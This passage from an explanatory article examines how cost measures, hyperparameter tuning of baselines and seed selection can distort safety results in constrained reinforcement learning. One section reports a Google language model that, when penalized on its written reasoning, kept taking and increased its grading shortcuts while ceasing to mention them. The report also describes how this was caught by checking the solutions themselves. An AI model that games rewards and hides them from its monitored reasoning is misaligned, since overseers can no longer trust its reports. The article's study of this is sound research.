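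The weight of a cost can also depend on when it occurs. Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint with a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks the weight of each later step, but report the undiscounted total. The two totals can be far apart. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is unsafe on a steady 4% of steps has a discounted cost of about 0.04/(1 − 0.99) = 4, but an undiscounted cost of 40 over a 1,000-step episode. A limit of 25 on the discounted total would let the robot be unsafe on a quarter of its steps.

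### Three policies with the same average

Researchers usually summarize the costs of thousands of steps as the final policy's average cost per episode. This average doesn't show how the cost is spread between episodes or within them.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that this average treats rare, severe events as equal to frequent, mild ones. They propose expected maximum consecutive cost steps, which is the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, averaged over episodes. This separates prolonged violations from occasional ones. They designed the measure to assess safety during training, but the same calculation works for a finished policy.

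In an invented example, every episode has 20 isolated unsafe steps under policy A and 20 in a row under policy B. Policy C has no unsafe steps in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in a row in the tenth. A quantile is the value that a given share of episodes doesn't exceed.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 80% quantile of cost | 20 | 20 | 0 |
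| 95% quantile of cost | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Average longest unsafe run | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The average cost doesn't distinguish the three. The longest run distinguishes A from B but not B from C, because it is also averaged over episodes. The 95% quantile reveals C's risk, while the 80% quantile makes C look like the safest of the three, so anyone who can pick the quantile after seeing the results can choose whether C appears safe.

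The longest run is a useful addition to the average cost, but it is misleading on its own. A robot that is unsafe on every second step has a longest run of 1, the same as policy A, although it is unsafe on 500 steps out of 1,000. The measure also gives a single catastrophic collision the same weight as a single graze.

Estimating a high quantile takes a lot of data. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each final policy over 128 episodes, which is enough to estimate the average reasonably well, but a 99% quantile estimated from them would depend on the worst one or two.

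### Averages and bad episodes in Sauté RL

Real results can resemble policy C. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that aims to keep the cost of every episode within the limit, not just the average. The agent observes how much of the permitted cost remains in the current episode, and a penalty replaces the normal reward once the agent has used it up.

They compared this method with TRPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, and with two Lagrangian versions of TRPO. One of these, PID-Lagrangian, adjusts the multiplier with a controller meant to stabilize training. In Car Goal, a robot has to reach a goal near an unsafe region, and each step inside the region has a cost. In Reacher, a robot arm has to avoid an unsafe area. The figures below are costs per episode, measured during training rather than in separate tests of the saved policies.

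| Method | Car Goal: mean | Car Goal: 90% quantile | Car Goal: 99% quantile | Reacher: mean | Reacher: 90% quantile | Reacher: 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, ignoring cost | 19.88 | 52.00 | 68.02 | 18.15 | 19.14 | 19.36 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51.00 | 64.07 | 6.44 | 12.44 | 14.85 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48.00 | 83.00 | 5.68 | 10.02 | 10.94 |
| Sauté TRPO | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.51 | 8.78 | 9.12 |

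In Car Goal, TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 16.65, although one episode in ten cost 51 or more. Sootla and colleagues set the limit in these navigation tasks at the average cost of TRPO without any constraint. They give a limit of 20 for the Point robot, and the same rule puts Car's at about 20. Because unconstrained TRPO already met that limit on average, the Lagrangian methods could meet it with little change to TRPO's behavior. The results show that an average within the limit can coexist with many high-cost episodes, but they don't show how TRPO-Lagrangian would behave under a limit low enough to require safer behavior.

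Reacher is a better test because unconstrained TRPO exceeded its limit of 10. TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average, yet its 90% quantile was 12.44, so at least a tenth of its episodes went over. Sauté TRPO stayed within the limit even at the 99% quantile. However, the Lagrangian methods had not converged on this task, and more training might have narrowed their spread.

A double pendulum experiment by Sootla and colleagues suggests how such a spread arises. They designed the task so that doing it well raised the safety cost. The methods with a limit on average cost learned to favor performance from some starting positions and safety from others, and the two balanced out across episodes. Something similar may explain the spread in Car Goal, where the robot starts at random places and a direct route probably crosses the unsafe region from only some of them.

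A quantile also doesn't measure how large the costs above it are. Sauté TRPO's 99% quantile in Car Goal was 0, so at most 1% of its episodes had any cost. For the mean to reach 0.22, those episodes must have averaged at least about 22, above the limit of roughly 20. The average cost over the worst 1% of episodes, called conditional value at risk, would have shown this.

### Harm during training

All of these measures can describe a finished policy. Safety Gym's cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training, so it also covers the harm a robot does while it learns. Ray and colleagues preferred it to measures that count only the cost above the limit, because equal total costs usually mean equal amounts of risk.

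They also acknowledged that a long run can average away a bad start. Suppose an agent is unsafe on 10% of its first million steps and 1% of the steps after that. After 2 million steps its cost rate is 0.055, more than double the 0.025 that matches Safety Gym's limit. After 10 million steps the rate is 0.019, within the limit, although the early damage is the same.

Tomilin and colleagues chose to measure the excess. With C(t) for the cost per episode after t training steps and d for the limit, their measure is:

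cumulative violation = average over training of max(C(t) − d, 0), divided by d

A cumulative violation of 0.5 means that the excess over the cost limit, averaged over training, was half the limit. This measure reflects swings in cost that the cost rate averages out. With a limit of 25, an agent with a cost of 50 for the first half of training and 0 for the second has the same cost rate as one with a steady cost of 25, but its cumulative violation is 0.5 instead of 0. However, the measure doesn't distinguish between costs below the limit, so steady costs of 24 and 0 both score 0.

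P3O, one of CRAX's leading methods, looks better or worse depending on the measure. It won more of the 24 comparisons of final policies than any other method. Among the four methods whose training Tomilin and colleagues compared on the level 1 tasks, it also had the highest average score for learning quickly, but it had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight tasks. On Humanoid Velocity, it exceeded the limit of 25 by more than 25 on average.

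All four methods ended within the limit on Humanoid Velocity, so a table of final results would show four safe methods. But three of them exceeded the limit during training. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within it but barely learned the task, so its result is little evidence of whether it can learn safely. If training takes place entirely in simulation, these violations harm nobody and only the final policy matters. The training figures are needed to judge whether a method can learn safely on a physical robot.

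### When training changes the measure

Training can also break the link between a measure and the behavior it is supposed to track. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google language model that reasons in writing before it answers. Training penalized the model for shortcuts, which are ways to earn a good grade without doing the task as intended, but the penalty accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

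According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. A reader who saw only that figure would have concluded that the model had stopped taking most of its shortcuts and that the penalty had worked.

In the solutions, however, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. The number mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, so the 61% drop in terminology would mostly reflect a change in how the model wrote about its shortcuts.

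Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer used to calculate the penalty. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to other models. Google could detect the problem because it examined the solutions as well as the model's account of them.

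## Hyperparameters and the tuning of baselines

Researchers can change a safety result without altering the published environment, cost limit or cost measure, because they choose the hyperparameters of their own method and of every baseline. Lagrangian methods are among the most common baselines in constrained reinforcement learning, and their results depend heavily on how quickly the multiplier responds to unsafe behavior.

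### The multiplier update

After each round of training, a Lagrangian method measures the policy's average cost per episode and adjusts the multiplier, its penalty weight on cost, by this rule:

new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + learning rate × (measured cost − d))

The max stops the multiplier from going below zero, where it would reward harm. With a cost of 60 and a limit of 25, the excess is 35, so one update adds 0.35 to the multiplier at a learning rate of 0.01 and 3.5 at a learning rate of 0.1.

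To compare the choices, suppose the policy's cost is 60 when the multiplier is 0 and drops by 20 for each unit increase in the multiplier, until the cost reaches 0. Real policies respond less neatly and with a delay.

| Updates so far | Multiplier (rate 0.01) | Cost (rate 0.01) | Multiplier (rate 0.1) | Cost (rate 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 53 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 47.4 | 1.0 | 40 |
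| 3 | 0.85 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 39.3 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 36.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

At the lower rate, the cost stays over the limit the whole time and takes 16 updates to come within 1 of it. At the higher rate, the first update overshoots, and the cost then alternates between 40 and 10 forever. Those two values average exactly 25, so averaging over training would make the method appear to keep to its limit. Whether the final policy meets the limit depends on which update the researcher stops at.

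The rule can also make a policy too cautious. Cost can't fall below zero, so with a limit of 25 the multiplier can drop by at most 25 times the learning rate in one update, but it can rise by much more. After ten updates at a cost of 60, the multiplier takes at least fourteen updates to return to its earlier value, even if the cost falls to 0. In the meantime, the policy gives up reward for safety that the limit doesn't require. Starting the multiplier too high has the same effect.

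All of this assumes that the algorithm knows the policy's cost. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that errors in cost estimates do more damage than errors in reward estimates. An algorithm can misjudge every reward and still choose well if it ranks the actions correctly, but the multiplier depends on comparing the cost with a fixed limit. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 24 and the estimate is 26, the multiplier rises when it should fall.

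### How sensitive Lagrangian methods are

The earliest tests discussed here date from 2022. In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) varied the multiplier's learning rate in two Lagrangian methods, each on one driving task. They found that raising it could degrade performance dramatically, and advised keeping it far below the policy's learning rate; in their main experiments it was 30 times lower. Later that year, in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported a test of the multiplier's learning rate in nearly the same words. The speed-limit part of that test again used a car, although the speed-limit task in the rest of the paper uses a four-legged robot. The two papers probably describe one experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

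Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, tested PPO-Lagrangian with four starting values for the multiplier and four learning rates. High starting values often made it overly cautious, while low ones could lead to long violations or swings in cost. The learning rate also affected the size of these swings. Their method, CSPO, was steadier, although its reward also fell when the multiplier started at 0.1. They present these results as learning curves on a few representative tasks and don't give the number of seeds, whereas their main comparison used five seeds and nine tasks.

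Both teams were proposing alternatives to the methods they found fragile. Tomilin and colleagues had less at stake because they were presenting a benchmark, and they found less fragility. They varied one hyperparameter at a time on three CRAX tasks, with three seeds per setting. Raising PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier learning rate tenfold left its final cost close to 25 on Point Goal and Point Push. On Reacher Reach, the cost rose from 24.0 to 28.3, which would turn a pass into a fail.

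The length of training may explain much of this disagreement. Belouadah and colleagues trained for 10 million steps and updated the multiplier once every 20,000, which gave only 500 updates. Tomilin and colleagues ran this sweep for 500 million steps and compared results at the end. A badly chosen learning rate can cause large swings early in training that have died away by then. If so, the multiplier's settings matter most for robots that learn in the real world and for anyone limited to a short run.

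Published learning rates are also hard to compare. CRAX's default for PPO-Lagrangian is 3, and the CSPO experiments use 0.035, but CRAX compares the cost per step with d/T, the limit divided by the length of the episode. In a 1,000-step episode, an excess of 35 is 0.035 per step, so one update adds 0.105 to the multiplier, and the equivalent rate in the formula above is 0.003. The equivalent rate is 0.015 in the 200-step Reach task and 0.0015 in the 2,000-step Push task, so the same excess cost per episode moves the multiplier ten times as far in Reach as in Push.

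### Ordinary settings and the CRAX ranking

The largest effects in CRAX's sweeps came from settings unrelated to safety. PPO, the algorithm underlying PPO-Lagrangian, has a clip range, which limits how much one update can change the policy. CRAX sets it at 0.3. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it to 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Point Push rose from 25.3 to 81.2, while its cost barely changed, from 24.6 to 24.9. Even a clip range of 0.2, which the CSPO experiments used, raised the reward to 74.7.

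FOCOPS, which won at every level of Point Push, doesn't use the clip range, so the default of 0.3 hurt only its competitors' results. The table shows the results at level 1 when each method uses its best setting from the sweep of general hyperparameters, counting only settings that kept the cost below 25.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, default | PPO-Lagrangian, best | FOCOPS, default | FOCOPS, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
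| Point Goal | 33.9 | 37.2 | 36.8 | 37.4 |
| Point Push | 25.3 | 81.2 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| Reacher Reach | 38.0 (cost 25.6) | 117.3 | 112.9 | 116.8 |

With default settings, FOCOPS earned twice as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push and three times as much on Reacher Reach. With the best settings, PPO-Lagrangian was well ahead on Point Push, and the two performed about equally on the other tasks.

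Tomilin and colleagues disclose in their main text that a lower clip range lets PPO-Lagrangian overtake FOCOPS on Push. For the main comparison, they kept the defaults from Brax, a library whose developers had tuned them for walking and running without constraints. Every method therefore had the same general settings, which didn't suit them all equally well.

Some differences in the sweeps may be noise, because three seeds are few. On Reacher Reach, PPO-Lagrangian earned 56.8 in a three-seed sweep and 100.2 in the ten-seed main results, apparently with identical settings and the same amount of training. The Reach figures in the table are therefore uncertain. The Push result is more reliable, because the lower clip range also raised P3O's reward from 34.0 and PID-Lagrangian's from 31.4, both to between 81 and 82.

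In those runs, a small difference in cost also separated the winner from the disqualified methods. With a clip range of 0.1 on Push, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 24.9, PID-Lagrangian 25.1 and P3O 25.9. Only PPO-Lagrangian was under the limit, although the other two earned slightly more reward. Trying many settings and keeping the best one that passes tends to select runs whose measured cost was low by chance, so the chosen policy needs a fresh evaluation.

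For most methods, hyperparameters affected cost much less than reward. The costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit on Point Goal and Point Push in all but one of the configurations tested. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to make a Lagrangian baseline look very unsafe after a long CRAX run, but it can easily make the baseline look useless, which helps a rival method presented as equally safe and more capable.

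Sauté RL was an exception. Its budget discount hyperparameter controls how the agent's remaining cost allowance changes over time. At 0.95, PPO with Sauté had costs between 84 and 102 on the three tasks. At 0.999 it met the limit, but its reward was negative on Point Goal and Point Push. No setting in the sweep made it both safe and useful on Point Goal. Sootla and colleagues had kept costs near zero in their own Car Goal task, but they used a different robot, a different task and TRPO as the underlying algorithm. Someone who read only CRAX would think much less of Sauté RL than someone who read the original paper.

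### How unequal tuning creates a gain

The Push results can support two papers with opposite conclusions. A team promoting FOCOPS could run PPO-Lagrangian with its defaults and report that FOCOPS doubles the reward at the same level of safety. A team promoting PPO-Lagrangian could tune the clip range, leave FOCOPS as it is and report a gain of 61%. Every number in both papers would be correct, and neither team would need to act in bad faith, since researchers naturally spend more time on the method they are developing than on one they want to beat.

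CSPO is a mild, disclosed example of uneven tuning. It adds a correction to PPO-Lagrangian that acts only while the policy is over the cost limit. The correction is larger where cost responds weakly to changes in the policy. A setting called α, between 0 and 1, controls the correction's strength, and with α at 0 the method is PPO-Lagrangian. Belouadah and colleagues used an α of 0.85 for the five walking, running and swimming tasks and 0.3 for the four navigation tasks, but each baseline had one set of hyperparameters for all nine. A matched comparison would also let PPO-Lagrangian use a different multiplier learning rate for each group.

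The CSPO paper defends α as bounded and easy to interpret, and suggests choosing it by how sudden and severe the violations are likely to be. It also tests a version that sets α automatically from the size of the current violation. This version kept costs about as close to the limit as a well-tuned fixed value did, but didn't consistently earn more reward. That is reasonable evidence that CSPO's safety doesn't depend on hand-tuning, but weaker evidence about reward. For the locomotion tasks, the text and the figure caption are also inconsistent about whether the fixed value was 0.85 or 0.3.

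Whether the extra tuning matters depends on the size of the gain. On Hopper, CSPO had a return of 1,692 and PPO-Lagrangian 607, and a slightly better α would be unlikely to create a gap that large. On Ant, the returns were 3,232 and 3,134, only 3% apart. On Point Goal, CSPO led by 9%. Ordinary tuning can produce a difference of that size, since lowering the clip range raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward by about 10% on CRAX's version of Point Goal. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS and several other baselines met the limit and had considerably higher returns than CSPO.

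A team can also change the baselines themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did with two of them in SafeRL-Kit. The first, Recovery RL, hands control to a backup policy when the situation looks dangerous. The original ends an episode at the first violation, but they removed this rule because they found that it kept agents from learning to drive well. The second, Safety Layer, corrects each unsafe action with a simple model of cost. Its inventors trained that model on data collected in advance. Zhang and colleagues instead trained it alongside the policy because they were concerned that the policy would later meet situations unlike those in the data.

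Both reasons are sensible, and the changes may well have helped the baselines. Even so, on a speed-limit task with 500-step episodes, Recovery RL had an average cost of 187 and Safety Layer 76, compared with 5.4 for the team's new method. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the original versions alongside the altered ones, so the result is evidence about SafeRL-Kit's versions but not necessarily about the methods as originally published.

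Leaving a baseline's settings unchanged can be just as misleading. The two 2022 papers list the same multiplier settings for their off-policy Lagrangian baseline, which learns from stored experience. On the speed-limit task with a car, the baseline was unsafe on about 1.5% of steps. On the version with a four-legged robot, it was unsafe on 27%, compared with 0.6% for the method that Zhang and colleagues were introducing. They acknowledge that Lagrangian methods are highly sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, so a different value might have narrowed that gap. They say they wanted to know which methods work across tasks without task-specific adjustment. That is a fair test, and useful to someone with no time to tune, but it doesn't show how well the Lagrangian method can do.

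### One baseline, three papers

Different papers can report different results for the same baseline. In *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) used the OmniSafe library to compare their method, PCRPO, with PPO-Lagrangian on Ant Velocity. They reported that PPO-Lagrangian could not ensure safety. Belouadah and colleagues also used OmniSafe, and their PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on Ant with a cost of 24.3. When Tomilin and colleagues ran OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian with its default configuration, the cost oscillated around 25.

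Differences in settings, library version, cost limit or length of training could each explain the conflicting results. So could the oscillation, since a cost that keeps crossing the limit may be above or below it depending on when it is measured. A reader who saw only the first paper would conclude that the standard baseline fails at this task, although two other teams got its cost to the limit or very close.

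Gu and colleagues argue that PCRPO avoids the problem because it has no multiplier to tune. It does have two slack values, which define a zone around the cost limit, and the algorithm optimizes reward, cost or both depending on where the current cost lies. Gu and colleagues tried four versions of the slack on a walking task, including some in which it shrinks during training, and report that all four balanced reward and safety better than CRPO, an older method without a multiplier. This suggests that the advantage over CRPO didn't depend on one lucky setting, at least on that task.

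### The disagreement over PID-Lagrangian

The ordinary Lagrange multiplier reacts slowly because it relies on a running total of past excess cost. PID-Lagrangian adds a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing, so that the penalty can respond before the total has built up. Each of the three terms has a weight, called a gain, that the experimenter has to choose.

Sootla and colleagues tuned PID-Lagrangian heavily for their Sauté RL experiments and still found no clear advantage over the ordinary version. Tomilin and colleagues did find an advantage in CRAX's level 1 tasks. With ten seeds, PID-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by less during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded it.

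These findings are compatible, because an advantage during training need not carry over to the final policy. PID-Lagrangian's final policies met the limit in 79% of CRAX's environments, compared with 96% for PPO-Lagrangian, though all five of PID-Lagrangian's failures were within 1.5 of the limit. The tasks also differed, and Sootla and colleagues built their version on TRPO, whereas CRAX uses PPO.

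In the CSPO experiments, PID-Lagrangian recovered from violations faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks, but it also had more violations on seven of the nine. Many brief violations can add up to less excess cost than a few long ones, so which method looks safer during training may depend on the measure used.

PID-Lagrangian's rewards differed even more between papers. On Safety-Gymnasium's Point Goal, Belouadah and colleagues report a return of 6.4 for PID-Lagrangian and 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. On CRAX's Point Goal, the returns were nearly equal, at 34.0 and 34.3. The tasks aren't identical, but nothing about PID control explains why it would reduce the reward by two-thirds on one and hardly at all on the other.

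The gains are a more likely cause. In CRAX's sweep on Reacher Reach, raising the gain on the current excess from 1 to 30 halved the reward, from 81.2 to 40.5. On Point Goal, the lowest value raised the cost to 28.3. The hyperparameter table in *CSPO* doesn't list the three gains, so readers have to look in the published code to check this explanation.

### Settings inside the code

Some choices act like hyperparameters, although few people would think to report them. Belouadah and colleagues describe α as the one additional parameter that CSPO introduces, but their appendix also describes a small constant that prevents division by zero, a lower and an upper bound on the strength of the correction, and a coefficient that smooths it over time. All four can affect how strongly the algorithm responds to a violation, but the table of hyperparameters doesn't give their values.

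The scale of the reward is another such choice. A programmer may multiply all rewards by a constant s to make training more stable. The algorithm then maximizes sR − λ(C − d), which has the same solution as maximizing R − (λ/s)(C − d). With s at 0.1, each unit of the multiplier weighs ten times as much against the reward, unless a later step rescales the terms again. The same starting value and learning rate for the multiplier can therefore have a weak effect in one program and a strong effect in another. By default, CRAX scales rewards by 0.1, and Tomilin and colleagues turned this off when they compared their PPO-Lagrangian with OmniSafe's.

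That comparison revealed a difference in how the two programs handle actions. At the start of training, the reward on Ant Velocity was about −175 in OmniSafe and −10 in CRAX. OmniSafe lets the policy output forces beyond what the robot's motors can produce, and the environment penalizes the robot for those forces before the simulator cuts them down to the allowed range. CRAX squeezes every action into the range first. The gap closed as both policies improved, so this choice mattered little to the final result, but it would distort any measure that averages reward over all of training.

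Two programs can also share a name but calculate the multiplier from different numbers. Wu and colleagues found that SAC-Lagrangian badly underestimated its own cost on two example tasks and satisfied the constraint poorly. They attribute this to its use of estimates, because an algorithm that looks for actions with a low estimated cost will tend to find the ones whose cost it has underestimated, and learning from stored experience makes the errors larger. To counter this, they train several estimators and add a margin that grows with the disagreement between them, which makes the size of the margin another hyperparameter.

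Tomilin and colleagues tested SAC-Lagrangian on four tasks in CRAX, and it met the limit on all of them. Their program raises the multiplier when the cost of actual episodes exceeds the limit, so errors in the estimates can't push the multiplier the wrong way. This may not be the whole explanation, because the policy still learns from estimated costs, and the two papers also differed in their tasks and amount of training. But a paper that describes its baseline only as "SAC-Lagrangian" omits how the multiplier is updated, which could determine whether the baseline meets the limit.

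Even a fair budget is hard to define. Tomilin and colleagues gave SAC and PPO the same 500 million steps of experience, but because SAC can learn from each step many times, they also fixed that number at 16 on average. On Reacher Reach, a full SAC run took 41 minutes and a PPO run took 13. Matching the two methods on computing time would have cut SAC's experience by about two-thirds, and a team could defend either rule. The choice can favor one method, so a reader needs to know which resource the researchers held equal and how many settings they tried for each method.

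## Choosing which seeds and runs to report

Training the same method twice gives two different policies, even with the environment, the cost limit and every hyperparameter fixed. The seed affects the network's starting weights, the layouts the robot encounters and the actions it tries. Researchers therefore train several times and average the results, but they still have to decide how many runs to make and which to report. Those decisions can make an unsafe method look safe even if every published number is correct.

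### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a method's true cost, its average over all possible seeds, is 27. The limit is 25, so the method is unsafe. If the costs of individual seeds have a standard deviation of 5, the average of n seeds has a standard deviation of 5/√n, which is 2.89 for three seeds. The limit is 2 below the true cost, or 0.69 of these standard deviations, and 24% of a normal distribution lies below that point. About one in four three-seed experiments would therefore make the method look safe by luck.

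Suppose a team tries five configurations, each with a true cost of 27, and reports the one with the lowest measured cost. The chance that all five measured costs exceed the limit is 0.76⁵, or about 25%, so there is about a 75% chance that at least one configuration looks safe.

| Seeds per configuration | One configuration looks safe | At least one of five looks safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 88% |
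| 3 | 24% | 75% |
| 5 | 19% | 64% |
| 10 | 10% | 42% |
| 20 | 4% | 17% |

Running more seeds helps, but it doesn't remove the bias from choosing which results to report. A team that tries five configurations with ten seeds each is more likely to report a false pass than a team that tries one configuration with a single seed.

These figures assume that runs are independent and errors are normally distributed. If the five configurations are nearly identical and share their seeds, their results will be correlated, and the 75% will drop toward 24%.

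The assumption of normal errors is often wrong. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. About 68% of the results departed significantly from a normal distribution. Some split into two clusters. On a pendulum task, for example, 30% of the runs of one algorithm, PPO, failed. They measured reward, but costs could split in the same way. If 70% of runs have a cost of 23.7 and 30% have a cost of 34.6, the mean is still 27 and the standard deviation is still 5. A three-seed average then passes whenever all three runs are good, which happens 34% of the time instead of the 24% expected with normal errors, so the example above would understate the problem.

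### The simulations in *False-Positive Psychology*

An unsafe method that passes a test by luck is a false positive. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much the rate of false positives rises when researchers have flexibility in running and analyzing a study. They generated random data with no real effect, so any effect they found was false. Psychologists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. In their simulations, a researcher compared two groups of 20 people and reported a finding if any permitted analysis was significant.

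| Choices left open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Which of two outcome measures to use, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether to adjust for gender or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome measure and group size | 14.4% |
| Outcome measure, group size and gender | 30.9% |
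| All four | 60.7% |

Checking the results often produced more false effects than adding people once. A researcher who started with ten people per group and tested again after adding each person to each group, up to 50 per group, found a false effect 22% of the time. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioral scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at their results.

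They also ran a real experiment and reported that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger. Every statement in the report was true, but the report left out a third song, most of the questions they had asked, and the fact that they checked the results after about every ten people. It also left out that the effect was significant only when they adjusted for the students' fathers' ages.

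The 60.7% rate applies to a researcher who studies a nonexistent effect and uses all four kinds of flexibility. It doesn't estimate how many published findings are false, although Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many later articles cited the paper to suggest that psychology has a high rate of false positives.

Most of these choices have counterparts in agent research, though adjusting for gender has no close one. Adding people until a result is significant is like adding seeds until the average cost is under the limit. In the invented example, a team that runs three seeds and adds two more if the first three fail would pass about 30% of the time, compared with 19% for a team that planned five seeds from the start. Choosing among outcome measures is like choosing between the average cost, the cost rate and a quantile after seeing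 all three. Dropping a condition is like leaving out an environment or a type of attack.

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, describe another parallel. Researchers may test several ideas on a benchmark, publish the most promising one and present it as the hypothesis they had all along. Readers then don't know about the other tests and can't take them into account.

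### Early evidence from reinforcement learning

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016, meaning that a difference this large should be very rare between groups that don't really differ. That p-value probably exaggerates how unusual the split was, because the test covered the whole of training and neighboring points on a learning curve aren't independent. Still, a researcher could have labeled one group "our method" and the other "baseline" and published the difference as an improvement.

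Henderson and colleagues also listed how many runs seven influential papers had reported. Most used three to five. Two averaged only their best runs, the top five in one paper and the top two or three in the other. Both papers disclosed this selection, but its effect can still be large. In the invented example, averaging the best five of ten seeds would lower the expected cost from 27 to 23.3.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined a benchmark of 26 Atari games on which most published results came from three or five runs. They trained five published algorithms 100 times on each game, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The median score varied so much between sets that one published ranking of two algorithms may have been backward. Reducing the uncertainty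 in the median to a reasonable level took 50 to 100 runs, more than most teams can manage.

They also reexamined results on Procgen, a set of 16 games, and calculated how likely each new method was to beat the method it was said to improve on in a randomly chosen game. For several claims the probability was only 50% to 70%, and for one it was 40% to 50%. These results don't mean that the researchers had selected their runs, because with few runs and a small true difference, the worse method will often come out ahead even in an honest experiment.

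### What changed in reporting

Statistical advice became more specific after 2017. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recommended choosing the number of seeds with a power analysis, a calculation of how many runs it takes to detect a difference of a given size. Agarwal and colleagues released the individual runs from their experiments, along with software for calculating confidence intervals from a handful of runs. They noted that the 2021 checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, included a question about whether authors had reported error bars. Bell and Kampman welcomed such checklists but pointed out that they were never binding.

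Some of this advice suits reward better than safety. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It gives stable rankings from few runs, but if applied to cost, it would discard the most dangerous quarter of the runs, which are the most important to count in a safety test.

Papers on constrained reinforcement learning still differ in how many seeds they use. The main comparison in the CSPO paper used five, while CRAX's used ten. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten after training all eight of their CRAX baselines with 20 seeds on the eight level 1 tasks. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each final score, a range constructed to contain the true average in 95% of repeated experiments. The margin on either side of the average shrank from about 90% of the average with two seeds to 40% with three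 and 22% with five, then narrowed only slowly as they added more.

These percentages combine reward and cost. If they held for cost alone, a five-seed average of 25 would have a margin of ±5.5. With ten seeds, the margin was about 5% on Point Goal and about 30% on Point Push, which would be ±1.25 and ±7.5 at a cost of 25. Costs may vary less than rewards, because most of these methods steer cost toward the limit. Even so, FOCOPS's cost of 25.1 on Point Goal is too close to the limit to show that the method is unsafe.

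Using few seeds can also hide how uncertain a result is. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, while later runs were very different.

Tanaka and Mahmood point out that a confidence interval measures uncertainty about the average, so it keeps shrinking as researchers add runs, even if a third of those runs fail. A narrow interval therefore doesn't show that individual runs are reliable. The standard deviation can also mislead. On the pendulum task, the cluster of failed runs fell more than one standard deviation from the average. They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile instead. A company that trains one robot gets only one run, so it needs to know how bad a run can be.

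### Repeated runs of language-model agents

Tests of language-model agents usually involve no training, but their results also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems for agents to fix. They paired three models with two scaffolds and ran each pair ten times at each of two temperature settings, which control how much chance affects the model's choice of words. For a given model, scaffold and temperature, the gap between the best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model, Qwen3-32B, scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% with the same scaffold and settings.

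Lowering the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose the most likely next word, didn't remove the variation. Rounding and the way servers group requests still cause tiny differences in the calculations. In one example, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens (word fragments). Then one run continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The two runs then used different commands, and only one fixed the problem.

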